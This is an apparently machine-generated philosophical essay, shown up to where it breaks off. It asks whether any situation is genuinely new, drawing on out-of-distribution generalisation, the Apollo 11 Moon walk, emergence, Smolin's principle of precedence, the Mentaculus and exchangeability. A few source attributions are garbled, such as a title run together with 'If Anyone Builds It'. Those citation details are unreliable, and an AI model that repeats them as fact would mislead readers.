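# Whether Any Situation Is Genuinely New, Given That All Share One Physical World

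## The argument that no situation is ever new

Some people argue that no situation is ever genuinely new, because every situation that any agent has met is an arrangement of matter and energy in one physical world. An *agent* is anything that observes, predicts and acts, whether animal, person or machine. A *situation* is the state of an agent's surroundings together with what the agent has to do there. The argument bears on learning from experience, which works only if later situations have something in common with earlier ones. The first walk on the Moon is a good test of this conclusion.

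In July 1969 Neil Armstrong stepped off the ladder of the Apollo 11 lunar module onto ground where no person had ever stood. Gravity there is one-sixth as strong as on Earth, so Armstrong weighed about sixty pounds, half of it suit and backpack. The backpack raised his centre of mass sharply. *First Steps* (Jones 1995), a chapter of NASA's annotated record of the mission, describes how he leaned forward to keep his balance and needed a few minutes before he could walk comfortably. Buzz Aldrin followed, tried different ways of running, and found a loping stride more stable than a kangaroo hop. He also hammered sampling tubes into the soil, hard enough to dent the handle, but got them only eight or nine inches down. Nobody had anticipated that lunar soil would be almost perfectly compacted a few inches below the surface.

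Much of the rest went as the astronauts expected. Armstrong radioed that moving around was perhaps even easier than in the one-sixth-gravity simulations on Earth. *One Small Step* (Jones, 1995), the transcript of those minutes, also quotes the post-flight debriefing, in which Armstrong called the rehearsals for the hatch and ladder "reasonably accurate". He said the dust stuck to his boots like powdered charcoal. Engineers could simulate lunar gravity years in advance because the same formula applies on the Moon and on Earth. The pull at the surface of any large round body is proportional to its mass divided by the square of its radius. The Moon has about 1/81 of the Earth's mass and 0.27 of its radius, so its pull is roughly 0.17, or one-sixth, of the Earth's.

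So was the walk new? Nobody had done it before, and nothing in it departed from the physics of a walk in Texas.

### Distributions, samples and support

The argument that no situation is ever new uses terms from statistics. A *probability distribution* assigns a probability to every possibility in some set, with the probabilities adding up to one. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes it as a mathematical function giving the likelihood of each outcome. For a fair die, each face has a probability of one-sixth. A *sample* is a case or batch of cases drawn from the distribution, such as one throw or a hundred. The *support* is the set of cases with a probability above zero. For the die, the support is the numbers one to six, so seven is outside it.

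A learner's examples come from a *training distribution*, and the cases used to judge it later come from a *test distribution*. *Generalisation* means getting cases right that were not among the training examples. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) gives the example of a program that learns to translate English into French from a large collection of United Nations documents. If the test consists of other UN documents, the two distributions are the same, and the program has to generalise only within that distribution. If the test consists of requests from ordinary users, the distributions differ, because the sentences are more colloquial, their lengths differ from those in UN documents, and some words turn up more often. The test cases are then *out-of-distribution*. Arjovsky measures generalisation by the gap between performance on the training examples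 and performance on new cases, where a smaller gap is better.

A situation can be out-of-distribution and still lie within the support of the training distribution. For example, someone who has learned to bet on a fair die might then face a loaded one that lands on six half the time. Every face has come up before, but the distribution has changed and the old bets lose money. Researchers disagree about how broadly to use the term. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) reports that some reserve it for classes absent from training, while others also count a change of style, context or domain.

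It is hard to tell which inputs are new to the largest language models, because their training text includes so much of what people have written. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by using a toy case. The experimenters train a model from scratch on short stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then give it stories with typos, so they know the typos are new to it. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) defines out-of-distribution inputs for models trained in several stages. An input is out-of-distribution for a stage if it is unlikely, in some specified sense, under the distribution of that stage's data; for instance, its probability might fall below a chosen threshold. It is out-of-distribution for the whole model if it is out-of-distribution for at least one stage that matters to the task.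 Outsiders often cannot inspect the data from the first and largest stage, which makes the definition hard to apply in practice.

### The argument in steps

The shared-distribution argument puts the whole physical world where these definitions put a particular body of examples. It runs as follows.

1. Every situation is an arrangement of matter and energy in one spacetime under the same laws.
2. So all situations come from one distribution.
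3. A situation is genuinely new to an agent only if it comes from a distribution other than the one behind the agent's experience.
4. So nothing is genuinely new to any agent.

Step 1 is ordinary physics, and the arithmetic of lunar gravity illustrates it. Someone who accepts the argument can still agree that the compacted soil surprised Aldrin. On this view, it surprised him because people had dug into only a limited range of soils, but it belonged to the same physical world as all the others.

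In step 2, the argument moves from laws to probabilities. I suspect many readers will feel that it appeals largely because it resembles an assumption machine learning researchers have made for decades.

 

*Prospective Learning* (2022) calls that assumption the "dogma" of much of the field: everything a learner learns from, and everything it later faces in a test, comes independently from the same probability distribution. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) spells out what the sameness involves. Write *x* for the input, *y* for the outcome to predict, *p* for the training distribution and *q* for the test distribution. Two equalities have to hold:

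- *q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*): each kind of input turns up as often in the test as in training.
- *q*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*): given the input, each outcome is as probable as before.

Theorists make the assumption because, if both equalities hold and the examples are numerous enough, a learner's average error on the examples is a good guide to its error on future cases. They don't have to believe that the equalities are true of the world at large. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) says that they rarely hold in practice, and mentions self-driving cars that meet novel driving conditions and medical classifiers that meet a different mix of patients or another hospital's protocols. Step 2 makes the much stronger claim that the equalities follow from physics. If Step 2 is right, the novel road and the familiar ones are all samples from the world's single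 distribution, and the car's examples merely happened to leave the novel one out. The argument needs both equalities for this, but shared laws bear more obviously on what follows from given circumstances than on how often those circumstances arise.

Step 3 is a definition that follows a common usage. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, call that usage "difference-in-distribution" and criticise it as ambiguous. It can give odd results. Suppose someone throws a fair die four times without seeing a five, and then a five comes up. By step 3 the five is not new, because it came from the same die as the other throws. Newness in this sense depends only on the source of a case, not on whether the agent has met anything like it before or has any idea what to do about it.

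Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3, so anyone who thinks the Moon walk was genuinely new has to reject the single distribution or the definition, unless they dispute the physics.

### Two views that contradict it

One opposing view starts from the same physics but concludes that every situation is new, because none ever repeats exactly. Armstrong could not take the same step twice, even on the same patch of dust, because his first step had left a print there. François Chollet, an AI researcher, comes close to this view in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, where he writes that any day in a person's life, looked at closely, is unlike every earlier day and any day their ancestors lived through.

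Taken strictly, though, the view makes it hard to explain how anyone learns anything, and Chollet does not hold it that strictly. He argues in the textbook that intelligence would be useless if the future had nothing in common with the past, and that it works because "nothing is ever truly without precedent". In what he calls the kaleidoscope hypothesis, all the world's apparent variety comes from endlessly recombining a fairly small set of basic elements. A person from the seventeenth century who saw a jet might describe it as a large, loud metal bird, and Armstrong's comparison to powdered charcoal describes something unfamiliar in the same way.

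That can sound like step 4, but Chollet rejects the reasoning that leads to it. In 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put a version of the opposite case to him in the interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Patel said that language models see so much in training that people have trouble telling whether an example is in the training distribution. He asked why, if everything is in distribution for the models, it should matter whether they can handle what is not.

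Chollet answered that no one can train a system in advance on everything it might meet, because the space of possible tasks is infinite, even millions of training tasks cover almost none of it, and the world changes every day. In his view, real-world cases do not come from a static distribution, and intelligence is the ability to cope with what one was not prepared for. He argued from evolution that if there were a distribution "for the world — for the universe, for our lives", humans would not need intelligence. Natural selection would have found the best fixed programme of behaviour and written it into the genes, as it has for many insects. Humans instead are born knowing very little and learn quickly, and they eventually built Moon rockets. If Anyone Builds It's *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a discussion associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, points out that none of their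 distant ancestors ever had to deal with such rockets.

The evolutionary argument is weaker than Chollet intends, because learning could be useful even if the distribution of situations never changed. A fixed distribution can still be too broad for a genome to encode a good response to every case in it. Chollet's wording allows for this, since he says at one point that fixed behaviour would suffice if the environment were "static and predictable enough", which requires predictability as well as stability. The infinity of tasks doesn't show that the distribution changes either, because a single distribution can cover infinitely many tasks. Only the claim that the world keeps changing bears directly on step 2, and whether it refutes that step depends on whether one distribution can include the changes as well.

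The disagreement with step 2 is about the world and does not depend on how well machines perform. Chollet made a wrong forecast in the same interview, but it was about models. He doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year on a set of puzzles designed to be unfamiliar to whoever takes them, and OpenAI's o3 reached 88% that December, according to the textbook.

### What hangs on the answer

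Suppose Arjovsky's translation program gets 95% of sentences right on fresh UN documents and 70% on users' requests. The 25-point gap would usually be taken to measure how badly the program copes with unfamiliar language. If step 4 holds, no test could be out-of-distribution, so no test could measure out-of-distribution generalisation. The program would have done worse on users' requests only because it had learned from too small or too lopsided a sample of the one distribution there is.

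If every situation were new, every test would be out-of-distribution, including the fresh UN documents. The label would then be as useless for telling tests apart as it would be if no situation were new.

The choice of remedy also depends on the answer. Arjovsky advises that when training and test data come from the same process, methods for out-of-distribution generalisation should not be the first thing to try. When the data come from different processes, the problem cannot be solved without assumptions about how the two are related, and most of the work is finding assumptions that are roughly true. Someone convinced by step 4 would stop looking for such assumptions and collect more examples.

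Researchers who reject step 4 still disagree about what their tests measure. Farquhar and Gal warn that people may believe they have made progress on out-of-distribution data when the progress holds only in limited cases. The blogger shash42, in *Does "generalization" generalize?*, complains that the meaning of "generalization" varies between discussions of language models, and proposes treating it as a continuous measure of how far a system can correctly extrapolate from what it has seen. By that measure, Aldrin's compacted soil could be fairly new and Armstrong's descent of the ladder hardly new. But this measure depends on the agent's own experience, whereas step 3 considers only which distribution a case came from.

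## Whether the world itself produces anything new

Step 1 of the shared-distribution argument combines three claims: the world always consists of the same matter and energy, the same laws always hold, and, by implication, the set of things that could happen never changes. Someone can accept one of these and doubt another. People who think the world does produce new things mostly dispute the second or third claim.

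"The same matter" has to mean the same kinds of particle under the same conservation laws, rather than the same bits of stuff in a new order. A muon, a heavy relative of the electron, has no parts, so the electron and two neutrinos it usually turns into within a few millionths of a second weren't inside it beforehand. The philosopher Paul Humphreys treats this as a case of real transformation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*. Hardly anyone disputes that the kinds of particle and the conservation laws stay the same.

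For the other two claims it helps to have a definition of a physical theory. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, take a theory to consist of a space of states and a rule for how states evolve. If *w*(*t*) is the state of the world at time *t* and *E* is the rule, then

*w*(*t* + Δ*t*) = *E*[*w*(*t*)].

If the laws involve chance, *E* gives probabilities for the possible next states instead of a single next state. The claim about laws is that *E* stays the same, and the claim about possibilities is that the space of states never grows.

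### New arrangements under old laws

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace believed both claims and added determinism, the view that each state of the world leaves only one possible future. In *Essay on probabilities*, he imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and could do the calculations. For such an intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". He illustrated this with a comet whose long tail had terrified Europe in 1456. Edmond Halley later recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same one, Alexis Clairaut calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and it returned in 1759, as astronomers expected. Laplace thought the path of a single molecule of air was just as regular, and that only ignorance made it look like chance.

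A follower of Laplace can still agree that new arrangements appear all the time. A protein 200 amino acids long, for example, can have any of 20 amino acids at each position, so there are 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, possible proteins of that length. If each of the universe's roughly 10⁸⁰ particles had made a different one every Planck time (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds) since the Big Bang, they would have made about 10¹⁴¹ by now. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) make this comparison in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* and say that even 10³⁹ lifetimes of the universe would not be enough to make them all. On these assumptions, it would take about 10¹¹⁹ lifetimes. Either way, a protein with a randomly chosen sequence has almost certainly never existed before.

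A determinist would answer that the earlier state of the world had already determined that this protein would appear, and when. "New" can mean either that something occurs for the first time or that nothing earlier determined that it would occur. In Laplace's universe, many things occur for the first time, but earlier states determined all of them.

Quantum mechanics, as most physicists read it, gives only probabilities for what a measurement will show. Other versions are deterministic and add variables that experimenters can't observe directly. Step 1 doesn't depend on which reading is right. If chance is real, nothing this morning determined that a particular atom would decay at noon. But the decay was already possible, and the same laws fixed its probability for this atom as for every other atom of its kind. Laplace would be wrong about the future, but the claims about laws and possibilities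 would still hold.

### Emergence

A flock or a brain does things that none of its parts do. Philosophers call this *emergence* and distinguish a weak form from a strong one.

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a large-scale feature of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulation, that is, by applying the rules repeatedly until the feature appears. His example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell survives only if it has two or three. None of these rules is about movement, yet a glider, a pattern of five live cells, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps.

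Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows wildly. After 100 steps it has become five stable blocks, a blinking pattern, a glider and some unstable debris. By step 150 there are three blocks and two gliders. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it grows for ever except to run it. When run, it settles down after 1,103 steps. Laplace's intelligence would get the answer sooner, but Bedau argues that even it would have to simulate the pattern to predict a weakly emergent feature.

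Weak emergence can therefore surprise anyone without adding anything to the laws. Carroll and Parola don't want surprise in the definition at all, because what counts as unexpected varies from person to person, and a result that looks impossible to derive may just be one that nobody has derived yet. They use a test instead. Let Φ be a map that simplifies a detailed state *a* into a coarse one, by throwing away detail. A coarse theory emerges from a detailed one if

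Φ(*E*_detailed[*a*]) = *E*_coarse[Φ(*a*)],

at least approximately and in the right conditions. Simplifying and then predicting has to give the same answer as predicting and then simplifying. The glider passes as long as it has empty space ahead of it. Someone can record only its position, phase and direction and move it one square every four steps, or can update every cell and look for the glider afterwards, and the two methods agree. The coarse theory has a new word in it, "glider", and every glider still follows from the rule for cells.

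The philosopher C. D. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, took seriously what is called strong emergence, which would add something to the laws. Someone who had never seen a clock could predict its behavior from its plan and the general laws of springs and wheels. But Broad thought that complete knowledge of silver, chlorine and all their other compounds might not be enough to predict the properties of silver chloride, even in theory. The compound contains only silver and chlorine, and its properties appear whenever the two combine in that structure. As far as anyone then knew, however, those properties followed a law of their own, which chemists could discover only by studying silver chloride. Broad concluded that elements might always show "unpredictable properties when put into new situations", and that this happened whenever chemists made a compound for the first time.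 If strong emergence occurs, experience of old situations can be no guide at all to a new one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia says that enthusiasm for emergence began to fade shortly after he wrote, as quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry eroded the boundaries between the sciences. One part of his argument has lasted better. Predicting what a whole will do always requires a law for how the effects of its parts combine, as well as knowledge of what each part does separately. For example, two taps that each deliver ten litres a minute may deliver less than twenty together if they share a pipe. People can predict what the clock will do because they found such a law in other machines and assume that it holds for this one.

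Consciousness is now the usual candidate for strong emergence, and the standard objection is that this would contradict known physics. Brains consist of particles such as electrons, quarks and photons, and quantum field theory clearly predicts how any given state of them will evolve. According to Carroll and Parola, those predictions have to fail in a brain if consciousness is strongly emergent. They call this conceivable but find it hard to imagine what the correct theory would look like. A strong emergentist can avoid this objection by holding that consciousness has no effect on anything physical, but consciousness would then not change how brains behave.

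*What is emergence, after all?* (2025) goes further and argues that invoking strong emergence for consciousness or social behaviour steps outside scientific method. That seems to be an overstatement. The basic equations of quantum mechanics take forces as inputs, so a force that arose only in certain complex structures would not contradict them, and experimenters could look for it. But they haven't found one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Brian McLaughlin's verdict that there is "not a scintilla of evidence". *Emergence* (2025), a review that ranges from physics to sociology, reports an impression that most physicists accept only the weak form, but it also cites George Ellis and Barbara Drossel, who argue that condensed matter supports the strong form.

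If strong emergence were discovered, a defender of step 1 could reply that the laws had always been the same but included a clause that applied to nothing until the first brain existed. Timothy O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong hold something close to this. They think particles have had the relevant dispositions from the start, but a Laplacian observer of the early universe would have had no hint of them. The reply keeps step 1 literally true but makes it much weaker, since nobody could have predicted what the first brain would do from what earlier situations revealed of the laws.

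### Laws that build up from cases

The physicist Lee Smolin doubts that there is a timeless rule. Smolin (2012), in *Precedence and freedom in quantum physics*, starts from the fact that when physicists repeat a measurement they have made many times, the results follow the same statistics as before. A timeless law would explain this, but so would what he calls the *principle of precedence*, which says that the outcome is a random pick from the outcomes of past measurements of the same kind on identically prepared systems. If 70% of those outcomes were "up", that alone gives the next one a 70% chance of being "up".

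A system without precedents would then be free of prior law. Smolin has in mind entangled states, in which two or more particles have joint properties beyond those each has separately. Particles could enter an entangled state that has never occurred before in the universe. No law would determine the first few results, and regular statistics would emerge only as cases accumulated. Some limits would remain, because Smolin keeps symmetries and the conservation laws that follow from them, including conservation of energy.

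Smolin also measures how much precedent a system needs. Let *N* be the number of outcomes that a single measurement can distinguish, and *K* the number of probabilities someone must know to predict the statistics of every possible measurement. In classical probability theory *K* = *N* − 1, and in quantum theory *K* = *N*² − 1. A system with two outcomes therefore requires one probability in classical theory and three in quantum theory, and a system with ten outcomes requires 9 and 99. Smolin interprets the larger number as greater freedom, because more past cases must exist before future ones become predictable.

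Smolin admits that the early cases are a problem. If the principle applied from the start, the second measurement would have only one precedent to copy, the third would have two identical ones, and the first random result would repeat for ever. He therefore needs another principle for this stage, and mentions a suggestion by the physicist Markus Müller that the simplest rule consistent with the first few results takes over. *The Autodidactic Universe* (2021), which tries to implement precedence in a machine-learning setting, raises the question of the missing precedents again.

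The phrase "identically prepared" raises another difficulty. If the match has to be exact, nearly every laboratory preparation is unprecedented, and physicists should see lawless behaviour everywhere. If a near match is enough, Smolin has to say how near, because most new states closely resemble some old one. He treats the notion of a copy as primitive and doesn't define it.

The idea might be tested by building entangled states that are very unlikely to have occurred before and checking whether they depart from the standard quantum predictions. Smolin's *Temporal naturalism* (2013), which suggests that precedence may be the only dynamical law of nature, points to quantum information laboratories as a source of such states. The results would be hard to interpret, because on a quantum processor a real departure from quantum theory could easily be mistaken for noise. *Quantum computers to test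 fundamental physics or viceversa* (2021) describes tests of two other quantum principles, using randomly generated states on such a processor. The experimenters had to modify the tests partly because of the machine's limitations, and they say the results can also serve as a benchmark of the machine.

Ordinary chemistry gives weak evidence against precedence. Chemists keep making new molecules and don't report a lawless period at the start, but a milligram of a new drug contains something like 10¹⁸ molecules, so precedents could accumulate before anyone took a measurement. Precedence and timeless laws predict the same results for repeated experiments, so only a departure from timeless laws in new states could favour Smolin's view.

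### A universe of unique events

Cortês and Smolin (2013), in *The universe as a process of unique events*, propose that no event repeats. In their model, events have no built-in place or date. Each is distinguished by its causal past, the network of earlier events that led to it, and no two events can have the same one. They derive this from Leibniz's principle that two things with all the same properties are one thing, not from observation. Experiments can still be repeated, they argue, because experimenters draw a boundary around a small system and ignore its relations to everything else, so that one run looks approximately like another within that boundary.

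This world without repetition still follows a law, a fixed rule that picks two existing events, whose signals meet to produce the next one. Cortês and Smolin simulated this in a universe with one dimension of space, starting in most runs from 40 events and generating 10,000 more. The rule picked the pair with the most similar pasts. At first the new events were scattered irregularly. Later a few stable, straight tracks appeared, which the two physicists call quasi-particles, and the pattern began to repeat. When they reversed the rule to pick the pair with the least similar pasts, the regularity set in even sooner.

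They explain this as novelty running out. Each new event involved a random choice of how many times the signals circled the small universe before meeting, but the initial events limited the possible positions in space to a finite set. A system with finitely many states and a fixed rule must end in a cycle. Every event in the model is unique, but one rule produces them all from possibilities already limited by the starting conditions, so the model gives little support to the view that new events fall outside the laws.

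The model is also far from real physics. To save computing time, the simulation reduced each event's past to a single number. Cortês and Smolin hope that later work will find the scale at which small systems stop being similar enough to repeat and their unique histories start to matter. Evidence of such a scale would be the test of their view. Until there is some, the uniqueness of events is an assumption of the model.

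### Uses that nobody can list

The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues object to the assumption that the set of possibilities is fixed. Kauffman uses the term *adjacent possible* to mean whatever is one step away from what exists now. Each evolutionary step brings other things within reach.

Longo and colleagues' main example is the swim bladder, a gas-filled sac that lets a fish hover in the water. It evolved from lungs. Water got into the lungs of some fish, and selection could turn the resulting sac of air and water into an organ of buoyancy. The swim bladder was in the adjacent possible once fish had lungs, and after it evolved, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live in it. Selection had not favoured the bladder as a home for worms, and Longo and colleagues say that the bladder *enables* the worm without causing it.

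Longo and colleagues argue that we can't name every new function that selection might find for parts of the human body in the next three million years, because we can't list all the environments in which a part might turn out to be useful, and could never know that the list was complete. They add that the uses of a part are indefinite in number and have no natural order, so no algorithm could list them. A physicist can write down the space of possible states before working out how a system moves through it, but they argue that in evolution the space itself keeps changing. For example, bones from the jaws of early vertebrates became bones of the middle ear and made a new kind of hearing possible. They conclude that there can be no equations of motion for life as a whole.

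The reply is that physics may have fixed something even if we cannot list it. A fish hovers when its average density equals that of the water. If its flesh is 5% denser than water, a gas sac taking up a little under 5% of its volume will balance it. That was true before there were any fish, and the space of physical states already included every arrangement of molecules that makes up a swim bladder. Any earlier list lacked only the description "organ of buoyancy".

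Longo and colleagues concede part of this. They accept that physics could ultimately explain how an existing heart behaves, and they call the state spaces of physics "our remarkable and very effective invention". If a space of possibilities is an invention, biologists may have to keep inventing new ones even if the world gains no new possibilities. Longo and colleagues also point to mutations that start with random quantum events. These events may well leave the course of evolution unsettled, but the decaying atom's future was also unsettled, even though its possibilities and their probabilities were fixed.

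Even a proof that no algorithm could list the uses would not show that physics leaves them open. A parallel case is the Game of Life, where no program can list all the finite starting patterns that never die out, even though the rule for cells fixes exactly which patterns those are. Conway proved that the game's patterns can carry out any computation, and it follows that no program can decide, for every finite starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. A program can list the patterns that do die out by running every starting pattern side by side and printing each one when its last cell dies. If another program could list all the survivors, the two lists together would decide every case, so there can be no such program.

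The objection has more force when the possibilities are kinds of organ, function and habitat. Biologists don't predict evolution atom by atom, and a fish doesn't choose where to feed that way either. An unchanging space of physical states doesn't give either of them a list of the organs, predators and habitats that might appear.

### What step 1 keeps

Two claims in step 1 still stand, that every situation consists of the same kinds of matter and energy and that the same laws hold everywhere. A great deal of evidence supports the second claim, whereas very little supports strong emergence or precedence. The claim about possibilities holds for exact physical states, but nobody has shown that it holds for the kinds of thing that people and animals recognise. Step 1 does not include determinism, so the world may well do things that nothing earlier determined.

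None of this says how probable any situation is, and step 2 needs a single set of probabilities as well as shared laws.

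## Whether all situations share one probability distribution

"Distribution" can mean a layout, like that of penguin colonies on a map, or an assignment of probabilities, like a table of the chances for each face of a die. Step 1 of the shared-distribution argument is about layout, since it places all matter and energy in one spacetime. Step 2 has to be about probabilities, because training and test distributions are probability distributions.

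In *Two Accounts of Laws and Time*, the philosopher Barry Loewer describes a view on which the whole universe consists of the distribution of fundamental properties across spacetime. "Distribution" here means the layout of those properties. There is only one such layout, so all situations share a distribution in this sense.

A probability distribution requires a set of cases and a *measure*, a rule that gives each part of the set a number. No number can be negative, the whole set gets 1, and two parts that don't overlap together get the sum of their numbers. Alan Hájek points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) that mass, length and volume obey the same rules once scaled to add up to one, and nobody takes them for probabilities. The Moon, for instance, has about 1.2% of the combined mass of the Earth and Moon, 2.0% of their volume and 6.9%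 of their surface. The layout fixes all three percentages, but none of them is the probability that a given person was on the Moon in July 1969.

A defender of step 2 could look for the probabilities in actual frequencies, in physical chance or in somebody's beliefs.

### Counting everything that happens

In finite frequentism, the probability of an attribute in a finite class is the proportion of the class that has it. If the class consists of all *N* situations that any agent ever meets, the first walk on the Moon and this morning's breakfast each have a share of 1/*N*. Every situation belongs to this class by definition.

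On this reading, step 2 does not depend on step 1. If gravity stopped working next Tuesday, the situations people met on Wednesday would also belong to the population. Step 2 would be true even in a world with no laws, so it implies nothing about how later situations resemble earlier ones.

Such proportions also do not always seem to be probabilities. Hájek observes that he belongs to a class of four objects that also contains the Eiffel Tower, Mount Everest and the southernmost sandcastle on Santa Monica Beach. Half of them are under seven feet tall, but it would be odd to conclude that he has a 50% probability of being that short. A proportion in a class of very different things may be only a tally. The tally also depends on how someone divides up the world, for example on whether Armstrong's descent of the ladder counts as one situation or one per rung.

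If there are infinitely many situations, the proportion of a given kind can depend on the order in which they are counted. The proportion of even numbers approaches a half when the whole numbers are listed in their usual order, but a quarter when they are listed as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on, with an even number in every fourth place. Both lists contain every whole number. Cosmologists have a similar difficulty with theories in which the early universe's rapid expansion always continues somewhere and keeps producing regions with different physics. Smeenk (2013), in *Predictability Crisis in Early Universe Cosmology*, says that predictions from such theories apparently require a measure over all the regions, and argues that problems would remain even if physicists found a unique one.

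Frequencies are more useful when there are at least two populations to compare. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) argues that machine-learning researchers should often work with finite populations instead of assuming that a true distribution lies behind the data, especially when the data are about people. A researcher would then have to ask how the people in a model's training data differ from the people it will be used on, and combining both groups into one larger population does not answer that question.

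### The Mentaculus

The philosopher David Albert argues in *Physics and Chance* that physics needs probabilities as well as laws. He imagines a rock moving through otherwise empty space under Newton's laws. Those laws allow the rock to throw out a particle and veer away, or to take itself apart into statuettes of the British royal family. Infinitely many exact states look like an ordinary moving rock, and in some of them the particles are arranged so that one of these things will happen. A physicist has to add that such states are extremely improbable to explain why nobody should expect it.

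Albert and Loewer have a proposal about where these probabilities come from. They call it the *Mentaculus*, after the "probability map of the universe" that a character draws up in the Coen brothers' film *A Serious Man*. It has three parts:

1. The dynamical laws, which determine how each exact state of the universe evolves.
2. The past hypothesis, which says that the universe began in a large-scale condition of very low entropy.
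3. The statistical postulate, which spreads probability uniformly over all the exact states compatible with that beginning.

The uniform measure comes from nineteenth-century physics. Ludwig Boltzmann considered a space in which each point specifies the position and momentum of every particle in a system. A description such as "a half-melted ice cube in a warm room" fits a region of this space, and the entropy is proportional to the logarithm of the region's volume. Nearly all of that volume consists of states that lead to more melting. If probability is proportional to volume, the ice will almost certainly go on melting.

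The same reasoning gives an absurd answer about the past. Newton's laws work equally well in both time directions, so nearly all the states in the region also came from states in which the ice was *more* melted. This implies that the ice cube probably formed by itself out of warm water. Loewer adds that, on this reasoning, New York probably fluctuated into existence within the last hundred years. The past hypothesis blocks these conclusions by excluding every history that did not begin with very low entropy.

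With all three parts in place, every statement about the physical world has a probability. Each permitted starting state leads to one complete history, and any physical statement *A* is either true or false of that history. So

*P*(*A*) = (volume of the starting states that lead to *A*) ÷ (volume of all permitted starting states).

Suppose, for illustration, that a hundredth of the permitted volume leads to a planet like the Earth, and a hundred-millionth leads to such a planet whose inhabitants walk on its moon. The probability of that moon walk is one in 100 million, but given such a planet, it is one in a million. In *Is the Mentaculus the Best System of Our World?*, Hemmo and Shenker quote two of Loewer's examples, the probability that an ice cube will melt within five minutes and the probability that Donald Trump will be impeached, each given the present large-scale state of things.

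Albert cites more than melting ice in support of the uniform measure. It also accounts for how often gases and liquids deviate slightly from the laws of thermodynamics, how specks of dust jitter in air, and which way pencils balanced on their points fall.

In *Statistical Mechanical Imperialism*, Weslake objects that evidence from thermodynamics doesn't support the probabilities the measure assigns to everything else. He borrows Albert's example of where spatulas are located. A uniform measure over the present state alone would make a spatula as likely to be in the bathroom as in an equal volume of the kitchen. Albert thinks the past hypothesis corrects this by making it reasonable to believe that people put spatulas where they are and want them in kitchen drawers. Weslake asks what rules out powerful aliens who keep moving spatulas to bathrooms and leave no large-scale trace. That story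 is compatible with a low-entropy beginning and with everything anyone can now observe, and nobody has shown that the Mentaculus makes it improbable.

Weslake then considers a rival theory, which Albert suggested. It replaces the uniform measure with the set of all measures that yield the same laws of thermodynamics. These measures give different probabilities for where a spatula is, so the rival theory gives no definite one. Both theories have passed the same tests, and Weslake considers it an advantage that the rival gives no definite probability where evidence is lacking. Loewer accepts that infinitely many other measures may do all that Albert needs the uniform one to do, but he would keep the uniform measure, because it is the simplest, until there is evidence against it. Simplicity may be a good reason to try the uniform measure first, but it is weak support for the claim that every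 situation in history has a definite probability.

If the laws are deterministic, the exact starting state has already settled whether anyone will walk on the Moon, which raises the question of what these probabilities describe. Loewer's answer draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who held that the laws of nature belong to whichever true description of the world best balances simplicity and informativeness. For example, listing every result in a long series of measurements on electrons would be informative but very complicated. Saying that each result is "up" with probability one half, independently of the others, is much simpler and still informative. On this account, the layout yields probabilities, but only given a standard for judging descriptions. *From Arbuthnot to Boltzmann* (2022) argues that this standard is partly pragmatic, which conflicts with Albert and Loewer's view that physics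 is the basis of everything else.

Hemmo and Shenker ask what supports the past hypothesis and the statistical postulate. If the support is observation, the two assumptions can be no more secure than the observations. Albert and Loewer want to use the assumptions to show that our records of the past are probably accurate, but Hemmo and Shenker think this would require a source of knowledge beyond physics. Wallace argues in *The local quantum vacuum as the Past Hypothesis* (2023) that current cosmology suggests one particular quantum state for the beginning of the universe, in which case the probabilities would come from quantum theory. There might therefore still be a probability map of the universe even if the uniform measure were abandoned.

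### One distribution over everything, or the same one each time

Suppose some such map is correct. It would still not give each situation the same distribution.

Suppose someone throws a fair die on Monday and a loaded one on Tuesday. The loaded die lands on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time. A single probability distribution covers all 36 possible pairs of results. It gives a five followed by a six a probability of 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, and a six followed by a five a probability of 1/6 × 1/10 = 1/60. This single distribution doesn't help a gambler who learns from Monday's throws and bets on Tuesday's, because the test distribution still differs from the training distribution.

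The Mentaculus is like that table, with whole histories in place of pairs. It can include all the changes Chollet had in mind when he denied that real-world cases come from a static distribution, but that doesn't make the world static. Step 2 would need to establish what machine-learning theorists assume, that each case comes independently from the same distribution. A single distribution over all histories doesn't establish this.

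### Exchangeability

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought that probabilities express how confident somebody is about something, and are not hidden properties of nature. He could still explain why people talk as if repeated events shared an unknown distribution. His explanation relies on *exchangeability*. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the definition: a sequence is exchangeable if its probability stays the same however someone reorders the results. In symbols,

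*p*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ) = *p*(*y*_σ(1), …, *y*_σ(n))

for every reordering σ and every length *n*.

Suppose Anna has a bent coin and thinks it equally likely that it lands heads 80% of the time or 20% of the time. For her, heads then tails has a probability of ½(0.8 × 0.2) + ½(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.16, and so does tails then heads. The order makes no difference, so she regards the tosses as exchangeable, but she does not regard them as independent. Two heads have a probability of ½(0.64) + ½(0.04) = 0.34, so after seeing one head she should raise her probability for the next from 50% to 68%, because the first toss is evidence about a bias that she thinks both tosses share.

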